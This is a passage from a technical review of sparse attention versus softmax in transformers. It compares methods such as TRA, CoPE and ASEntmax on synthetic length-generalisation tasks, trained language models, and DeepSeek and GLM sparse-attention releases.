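The flip-flop task gives the model a sequence of instructions to write, ignore or read, each followed by a bit. At "read", the model must return the bit from the most recent "write". For example, "write 1, ignore 0, ignore 0, read" should give 1. In the harder test, 98% of the instructions are "ignore", so the model has to work across long gaps. The induction task gives a string of unique symbols, then repeats one of them, and the model must name the symbol that followed it the first time. The copying task uses only ten symbols, so the model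 often needs several preceding symbols to know where it is in the string. Induction and copying used inputs of up to 50 symbols in training and up to 300 in testing.

The baselines included three that separate some of TRA's ingredients:

- The Forgetting Transformer uses a learned gate to favour recent tokens, much as TRA does, but it counts ordinary distance and removes nothing.
- CoPE, or contextual position encoding, counts positions according to how well tokens match the query, but it also keeps every token in the softmax.
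- The Differential Transformer computes two sets of softmax weights and subtracts one from the other to cancel noise. It uses rotary position encoding.

| Test | Rotary softmax | Differential Transformer | Forgetting Transformer | CoPE | TRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-flop, mostly "ignore" | 72.8% | 77.8% | 93.4% | 95.1% | 100% |
| Induction, lengths 50–100 | 7.9% | 4.4% | 15.0% | 20.4% | 100% |
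| Induction, lengths 200–300 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Copying, lengths 100–200 | 0% | 0% | 66.0% | 40.9% | 99.9% |
| Copying, lengths 200–300 | 0% | 0% | 3.5% | 2.1% | 98.2% |

No baseline, including four others left out of this table, got a single induction answer right beyond length 100. TRA hardly lost any accuracy.

Two other versions of TRA would have been useful comparisons, but Opper and colleagues did not test them. One removes keys but counts ordinary distance. The other counts distance over the relevant keys but keeps the rest in the softmax. CoPE comes close to the second version, but it uses a different position scheme, so its lower scores may have other causes.

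The paper's explanation for induction relies on both ingredients. To find the symbol after an earlier "a", the model must first let each token attend to its predecessor. A gate that favours nearby tokens favours the token itself most. With a gate of 0.01 and ordinary distance, the predecessor starts 4.6 points behind, and its content score has to make up the difference. TRA can remove the token itself by giving it a score below zero, so that the predecessor becomes the nearest key. Removal matters here because it changes the distances. Avoiding the small weight that softmax would leave on the token itself may matter less.

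A second test from the same paper suggests that contextual distance alone can provide much of the benefit on longer inputs. The input has an instruction, a trigger symbol and a string, and the model must return the symbol just before or just after the first or last occurrence of the trigger. In the string "b c x a k l c a z t y a b" with the trigger "a", the symbol before the first occurrence is "x" and the one before the last is "y". Training strings had up to 50 symbols, and test strings had 51 to 500.

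| Instruction | Rotary softmax | Differential Transformer | Forgetting Transformer | CoPE | TRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first | 99.3% | 92.0% | 51.7% | 100% | 95.6% |
| Before the first | 98.7% | 93.5% | 57.8% | 100% | 99.0% |
| After the last | 38.1% | 27.7% | 65.0% | 89.5% | 99.8% |
| Before the last | 33.9% | 23.3% | 76.4% | 91.3% | 100% |

CoPE scored between 89.5% and 100% without removing any tokens. It did better than TRA on the first occurrence but worse on the last, which fits TRA's preference for recent keys. The Forgetting Transformer, which has a gate but no contextual distance or token removal, did far worse than both.

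The Differential Transformer is a poor test of whether removing noise helps, because its results track those of ordinary softmax with the same rotary encoding. On induction just beyond the training length, the two scored 4.4% and 7.9%, a smaller gap than the variation of about 12 points between runs of the rotary model. If the position encoding fails first, any benefit from cleaner weights won't appear in the scores. Veličković and colleagues raise a separate doubt, which is that the subtraction comes after both softmax calculations, when dispersion may already have diluted the weights.

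The flip-flop results also depend on the baselines. Opper and colleagues did not test ALiBi, and *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* found that softmax with ALiBi scored at least 99.7% on its own flip-flop test at every length up to 32,768 tokens, after training on at most 64. That test was easier in one way, though, because 10% of the instructions in its sparse version were "write", so the last "write" was usually within a few dozen instructions of the end, however long the input. In the harder test from Opper and colleagues, at most 2% were "write", so the last one was usually further from the end, but the sequences had a fixed length of 512 tokens.

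### Whether reversing and sorting test composition

*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* describes reversing and sorting as tests of compositional generalisation, but they fit the term only in its broad sense, which includes producing longer outputs. The training strings mixed the 32 symbols freely, and the researchers withheld no combination. A random 64-token string is almost certainly new to the model, yet every attention function with the mixed position scheme scored 100% on such strings. Softmax failed only on longer strings, so the tasks test what Hupkes and colleagues call productivity, not systematicity.

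Longer strings contain some new combinations. Each symbol occurs on average about twice in a string of 64 tokens and about 16 times in one of 512, so a model sorting the longer string has to track many more copies of each symbol than it usually saw in training. This may be why every method scored 0% on sorting at 8 times the training length. If the difficulty is counting repeats, removing irrelevant tokens would not solve it, because all the copies are relevant.

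An output counts as correct only if every token is right, which may also make these failures look more complete than they are. If errors were independent, a model that got 99% of tokens right would produce a perfect string of 512 tokens only 0.6% of the time. On reversal at 4 times the training length, assuming an output of 256 tokens, the 96.4% for ASEntmax would correspond to 99.99% of tokens correct and the 28.5% for unscaled α-entmax to 99.5%. Softmax's 0% on a thousand test strings would be consistent with up to about 97% of tokens correct. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since one wrong token can disrupt the rest of the output, but a score for each token would show whether softmax failed to apply the rule or made only occasional errors.

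A compositional version of the reversal test could keep certain pairs of neighbouring symbols out of the training strings, then test on strings that contain those pairs. The test strings would have 32 to 64 tokens, as in training, so any difference in results between attention functions would come from how they recombine familiar symbols.

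## Evidence from trained language models

Sparse attention has helped language models predict and search texts longer than those they trained on, much as it helped small models on longer inputs. Whether it helps them recombine familiar parts is unknown, because none of these researchers kept chosen combinations out of the training text. The largest models with sparse attention, which Chinese companies have released since 2025, perform about as well as dense ones where the two have been compared. Their developers adopted sparse attention mainly to cut costs.

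### Predicting longer texts and finding passkeys

*Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* compares language models of 420 million parameters that differ in their attention function. Each model was trained on 7 billion tokens, in passages of up to 2,048 tokens, and used the mixed position scheme from the synthetic tests.

The models scored about the same on six short-text benchmarks, but on three of them every model scored close to chance. The clearest gap was on LAMBADA, where the model has to predict the last word of a passage. ASEntmax got 34.3% right and softmax 30.9%. On PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, softmax led by 65.1% to 63.8%.

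The models differed much more on longer texts. The table gives each model's perplexity on scientific papers from ArXiv and PubMed, and the share of passkeys it found in a long stretch of filler text. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

| Test and text length | Softmax | Scalable-Softmax | α-entmax, fixed scale | ASEntmax |
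|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv perplexity, 2,000 tokens | 17.10 | 17.02 | 16.85 | 16.86 |
| ArXiv perplexity, 16,000 | 12.71 | 12.31 | 10.07 | 10.01 |
| PubMed perplexity, 2,000 | 18.05 | 17.84 | 17.64 | 17.69 |
| PubMed perplexity, 16,000 | 18.23 | 14.72 | 13.02 | 12.90 |
| Passkeys found, 4,000 | 94.2% | 99.2% | 89.0% | 100% |
| Passkeys found, 16,000 | 0.8% | 75.2% | 1.2% | 97.4% |
| Harder passkey test, 8,000 | 0% | 14.8% | 7.2% | 25.4% |

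Sparsity and scaling contribute differently on the two kinds of test. On ArXiv papers of 16,000 tokens, ASEntmax beats softmax by 2.70 points and α-entmax with a fixed scale beats it by 2.64, so the learned scaling adds almost nothing. On the passkey test, the same α-entmax model fails almost completely, while Scalable-Softmax, which never assigns zero weight, finds three quarters of the passkeys.

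A plausible explanation is that most words depend on nearby text. With ALiBi, α-entmax gives distant tokens zero weight, so thousands of irrelevant tokens would not affect the prediction of the next word. Finding a passkey instead depends on the heads without a position term, whose attention has to stay sharp enough to pick out one token among 16,000.

ASEntmax finds more passkeys than Scalable-Softmax, but its scaling is also finer, varying by head and query. The published language tables don't include softmax with this finer scaling. In the synthetic recall task, softmax scored 21.7% with the finer scaling and 26.7% without it at the longest length, which gives some reason to think that ASEntmax's zero attention weights explain part of the gap. The tables also have no error margins, and the softmax baseline might score differently under another training procedure.

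Yang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Sparse Weights*, found a more limited benefit. In their length test, with five training runs per method, α-entmax had a clear advantage at 4 and 8 times the training length. At 16 and 32 times, the error margins on that advantage included zero.

### Wikipedia text and the preference for recent words

Opper and colleagues tested TRA, which removes low-scoring keys before counting distance, on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about 100 million tokens. Their models had about 100 million parameters and trained on windows of only 128 tokens. At that length, TRA reached a perplexity of 30.04 and rotary softmax 30.11, a difference smaller than the variation between runs of TRA. Harm to ordinary learning had been among their concerns, but removing keys did not cause it. The Differential Transformer did best, at 29.46.

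As the window widened to 4,096 tokens, most of the models quickly got worse. CoPE held up until about 10 times the training length. TRA and the Forgetting Transformer kept improving up to 32 times the training length, with TRA slightly ahead.

The Forgetting Transformer has the same learned gate as TRA but never removes tokens. The gate therefore probably accounts for most of the benefit on longer Wikipedia text, and token removal accounts for the small remainder. The Forgetting Transformer failed at longer lengths on the synthetic induction task, but predicting the next word of an article seldom requires such an exact lookup.

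### A small change to Llama-7B

Chen and colleagues also tried their method, which combines soft thresholding with the transfer of attention weights between examples, on Meta's open language model Llama-7B. They froze the original parameters, trained 128 new ones on commonsense benchmarks, and compared the result with LoRA, a standard way to fine-tune a model by training small add-on matrices.

| Model | Trained parameters | HellaSwag | Average of six benchmarks |
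|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | none | 76.1% | 70.5% |
| With the new method | 128 | 80.6% | 71.9% |
| With LoRA | 55.9 million | 83.4% | 75.6% |
| With LoRA and the new method | 55.9 million | 81.6% | 76.3% |

A gain of 1.4 points is large for 128 parameters. About half of it comes from HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage. The average gain on the other five benchmarks is about 0.9 points. When Chen and colleagues added the method to LoRA, the HellaSwag score fell by 1.8 points while the average rose. With DoRA, a variant of LoRA, the method added only 0.3 points.

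The experiment provides little evidence about softmax, because the modified model probably still used it. Chen and colleagues set the new parameters to zero at the start so that the modified model would behave exactly like the original. Soft thresholding with a threshold of zero leaves every score unchanged, whereas softmax does not, so the two models can match at the start only if the thresholding is applied in addition to softmax.

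It is also unclear what the transfer step did, because ordinary text has no example panels and Chen and colleagues do not explain what took their place. They did not train the threshold and the transfer parameters separately, or compare them with 128 parameters of another kind. Tuning any small set of parameters on a benchmark's training questions might raise the score a little.

None of the six benchmarks tests new combinations of known parts. They cover everyday situations, elementary science and pronoun reference, and Llama-7B's training text may have contained very similar questions. Chen and colleagues describe the use of their approach in large pre-trained models as unexplored.

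### How concentrated softmax already is

Setting the attention weights of irrelevant tokens to exactly zero can change a language model only to the extent that softmax gives those tokens weight. If training has already made that weight almost zero, there is little to gain.

In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) trained softmax models of 1.2 billion parameters on passages of 256 to 8,192 tokens, with the same amount of computation for each. They counted the attention weights below 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.000001. Models trained on longer passages had more of these small weights, whatever the length of the test text.

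The largest of the three cut-offs is a poor measure of concentration. If a head spread its weight evenly over 8,192 tokens, each would get about 0.00012, so every weight would count as tiny. Entropy does not have this problem, and it also fell as the training passages grew. Softmax models can therefore learn to concentrate more when trained on passages with more tokens to ignore, which should postpone dispersion. More concentration did not always mean better predictions, though. Perplexity improved from 18.51 with passages of 256 tokens to 14.51 with 2,048, then worsened to 16.30 with 8,192.

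Yang and Li measured attention in released models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, on texts of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. They counted a weight as large if it was more than a tenth of the largest weight for the same query. In at least 96% of the heads they analysed in each model, the number of large weights grew more slowly than the length of the text. The most concentrated heads typically had one to seven large weights. Heads with more diffuse attention in Qwen and GPT-OSS had 12 to 19 on the longest texts.

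Many small attention weights can add up to a large share of the total. A head could give ten tokens 5% each and spread the other half of its weight over 10,000 tokens, at 0.005% each. A map of its attention would show only the ten bright spots, though half the output would come from the other tokens. Yang and Li prove a formula for the share of tokens needed to cover a given amount of the weight when scores follow a normal distribution. With a standard deviation of 1, covering 90% of the weight takes about 61% of the tokens. With a standard deviation of 3, the same formula gives about 4%. The share also changes with length. A curve fitted to the models' attention at 4,000 tokens was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in predicting the number of tokens needed at 128,000.

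Some of the large weights belong to attention sinks. In the dense 1.45-billion-parameter model that Haris and colleagues trained for comparison, the first few tokens of a text received more than half of the attention weight. This makes softmax look selective without selecting relevant content.

### Whether the leftover weight does harm

The argument against softmax holds only if the small weights do damage, and there are two reasons they may not. One is that the value vectors of irrelevant tokens can cancel. If they point in many different directions, their average is close to zero, and their weight mainly shortens the output, which a later normalisation step can undo.

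Haris and colleagues built Elastic Threshold Attention around this effect. Training pulls the low scores towards zero, which leaves those tokens with nearly equal weights. The largest is about twice the average, compared with nearly 16 times under ordinary attention. Dropping these tokens during text generation then had little effect on perplexity. At 2,048 tokens, the model's perplexity on a Wikipedia test was 19.39 with 43% of the earlier tokens, compared with 19.35 for the dense model with all of them.

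Which tokens remain matters. When Haris and colleagues limited the dense model to the most recent 256 tokens, perplexity rose to 25.63, though this also left it with fewer tokens, 23% on average. The threshold also needs to depend on the query. A version with one fixed threshold per head kept 2.13 times as many tokens as the version that computed a threshold for each query. The first layer of the full model kept about 96% of the tokens and one of the middle layers kept fewer than 8%, so a single level of sparsity would not suit every layer.

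Their retrieval tests include a task that resembles function composition, in which the model must trace a variable's value through two assignments. At 2,048 tokens the sparse model got 88% right and the dense one 87%. Across four retrieval tasks the averages were 88.0% and 85.0%, with error margins of about 3 points. At 4,096 tokens, twice the training length, both fell to 55.6%. Selecting tokens therefore preserved the dense model's abilities but did not clearly improve them, either on chained lookups or on longer inputs.

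The other reason is that some tasks need the small weights. Yang and Li analysed a head that looks for one informative token in a noisy background. Dispersion can leave that token with a tiny share of the softmax weight even when its score is among the highest. Keeping only the top k tokens then helps if the answer lies in that one token, and hurts if the answer is an average over the whole text. In a simulation, top-k switched between helping and hurting as the theory predicts. But on real retrieval and aggregation tasks with a released dense model, full attention and top-k did equally well within the margin of error.

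Yang and Li also tested methods that delete stored tokens from released models to save memory. With half of the stored tokens deleted, Llama-3.1-8B scored 79.2% on a set of long-text tasks at 64,000 tokens, compared with 79.9% with all of them kept. If attention to unimportant tokens had been interfering with the model's output, deleting them should have raised the score. The model may have learned to compensate for these tokens during training, so this result does not rule out a benefit from training with sparse attention.

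### Sparse attention in released models

The largest experiments with sparse attention are commercial products. In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company DeepSeek describes a method that selects up to 2,048 earlier tokens for each query, from texts of up to 128,000 tokens. A small extra network, the indexer, uses little compute to score every earlier token, and the main attention layer attends only to the tokens with the highest scores. The weights among the selected tokens still come from softmax, as the formula in *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) shows.

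To process long texts with less computation without losing quality, DeepSeek started from a finished dense model, V3.1-Terminus, and froze everything except the indexer. It trained the indexer to predict which tokens the dense attention favoured, measured by the sum of the attention weights from all heads. DeepSeek then trained the whole model with the selection switched on for another 944 billion tokens. The method therefore copies the preferences of softmax attention and drops the tokens with low weights, and at least at first it would also copy softmax attention's mistakes.

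All heads in a layer share the same 2,048 selected tokens, so a head still gives some weight to tokens that are relevant only to other heads. When a text has 2,048 tokens or fewer, the selection drops nothing and attention is fully dense. SCAN commands and COGS sentences are far shorter than that, so this kind of sparse attention cannot correct any harm that dense weights do on these tests.

DeepSeek compared the experimental version of its sparse model, V3.2-Exp, with the dense one. The two scored similarly on standard benchmarks and had closely matched ratings on Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two models' answers. The sparse model scored four points higher on AA-LCR, an independent test of reasoning over long documents. *Joint Subspace Sparse Attention for Efficient Long-Context Decoding* (2026) confirms that the two models' architectures differ only in attention. But the sparse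 model also had the extra training, which could explain its higher score.

Zhipu AI, another Chinese developer, made a better-matched comparison for its model GLM-5. According to *GLM-5* (2026), the company adapted a dense model to DeepSeek's method with only 20 billion more training tokens, then fine-tuned the dense and sparse versions on the same data. The two versions matched in training loss and benchmark scores. The report cites DeepSeek's results as proof that 90% of attention entries in long texts are redundant.

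Softmax's small weights can be redundant without being harmful. If they hurt these models' performance, the sparse versions should have done better than the dense ones, but the developers report parity. This is evidence against a large effect on the abilities that ordinary benchmarks measure, but these tests would not detect a small effect or one limited to unfamiliar combinations. Such comparisons may also become rarer, since GLM-5.2, a later model in the series, has no dense version to compare it with.

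### The case that sparse attention costs capability

Ding (2026) argues in *Average-Case Lower Bounds For Sparse-Attention LLMs* that selecting tokens makes models worse. Ding lists six families of open models that use top-k selection: DeepSeek, GLM, MiniMax, Qwen, Tencent's Hunyuan and Kimi. According to Ding, the gap between the strongest open models and the closed ones grew from about three months in October 2025 to about six in late 2026, while sparse attention was spreading.

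Ding supports this with a theorem about a task in which the model must summarise the whole input and then do a lookup. The input contains a table of N bits and several blocks of other bits. Each block gives one binary digit of an address. The digit is 1 if the block contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. The model must output the table entry at that address. For example, with a table of eight entries, the blocks 10, 11 and 01 give the digits 1, 0 and 1. The address is therefore 101, binary for 5, and the answer is the entry numbered 5.

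A Transformer with two layers of full attention can solve this task perfectly by computing the address in the first layer and looking it up in the second. Ding proves that a top-k model with a fixed number of layers L does barely better than guessing on large random inputs if k grows more slowly than N^(1/(L − 1)) and the token vectors stay small. This holds even if the output can depend on every token. For example, with three layers and k = N^0.4, information from N^1.2 tokens could in principle reach the output, more than the N tokens in the input.

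The task is compositional in that one operation uses the result of another, so the theorem gives a case where discarding tokens makes composition harder. However, it hardly applies to the released models, because Ding also proves that a top-k model can compute an exact solution once k^(L − 1) exceeds N. With k = 2,048 and three layers, k^(L − 1) is about 4.2 million, more than the length of a million-token text, and large language models have dozens of layers.

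The timing is weak evidence too. Ding acknowledges that computing power and training methods contribute to the gap, and gives no evidence about the attention that closed models use. DeepSeek was already describing a widening gap in December 2025, before the other five families on Ding's list had adopted sparse attention. Its diagnosis was nearly the opposite of Ding's, since it named the amount of computation dense attention needs on long texts as one of three causes, along with too little computation in the later stages of training and weaker performance as agents.

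Companies with closed models disclose few details of their attention layers. The leading models of late 2026 carry out long chains of reasoning, but outsiders cannot tell whether they use dense attention, sparse attention or a mixture. If some of them use dense attention, then dense weights do not prevent long reasoning. If they use sparse attention, their success still would not show that the zero weights helped.

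A version of DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model whose sparse attention uses top-k selection, performed at gold-medal level on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, so top-k selection is compatible with difficult reasoning. However, a model that writes out its reasoning can store each intermediate result as text and look it up later, which is easier than combining several operations in a single forward pass.

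Researchers could give DeepSeek's dense and sparse models the same test of compositional generalisation, since both are public. The two kinds of attention differ only on inputs longer than 2,048 tokens, so the test would also measure how the models handle long inputs.
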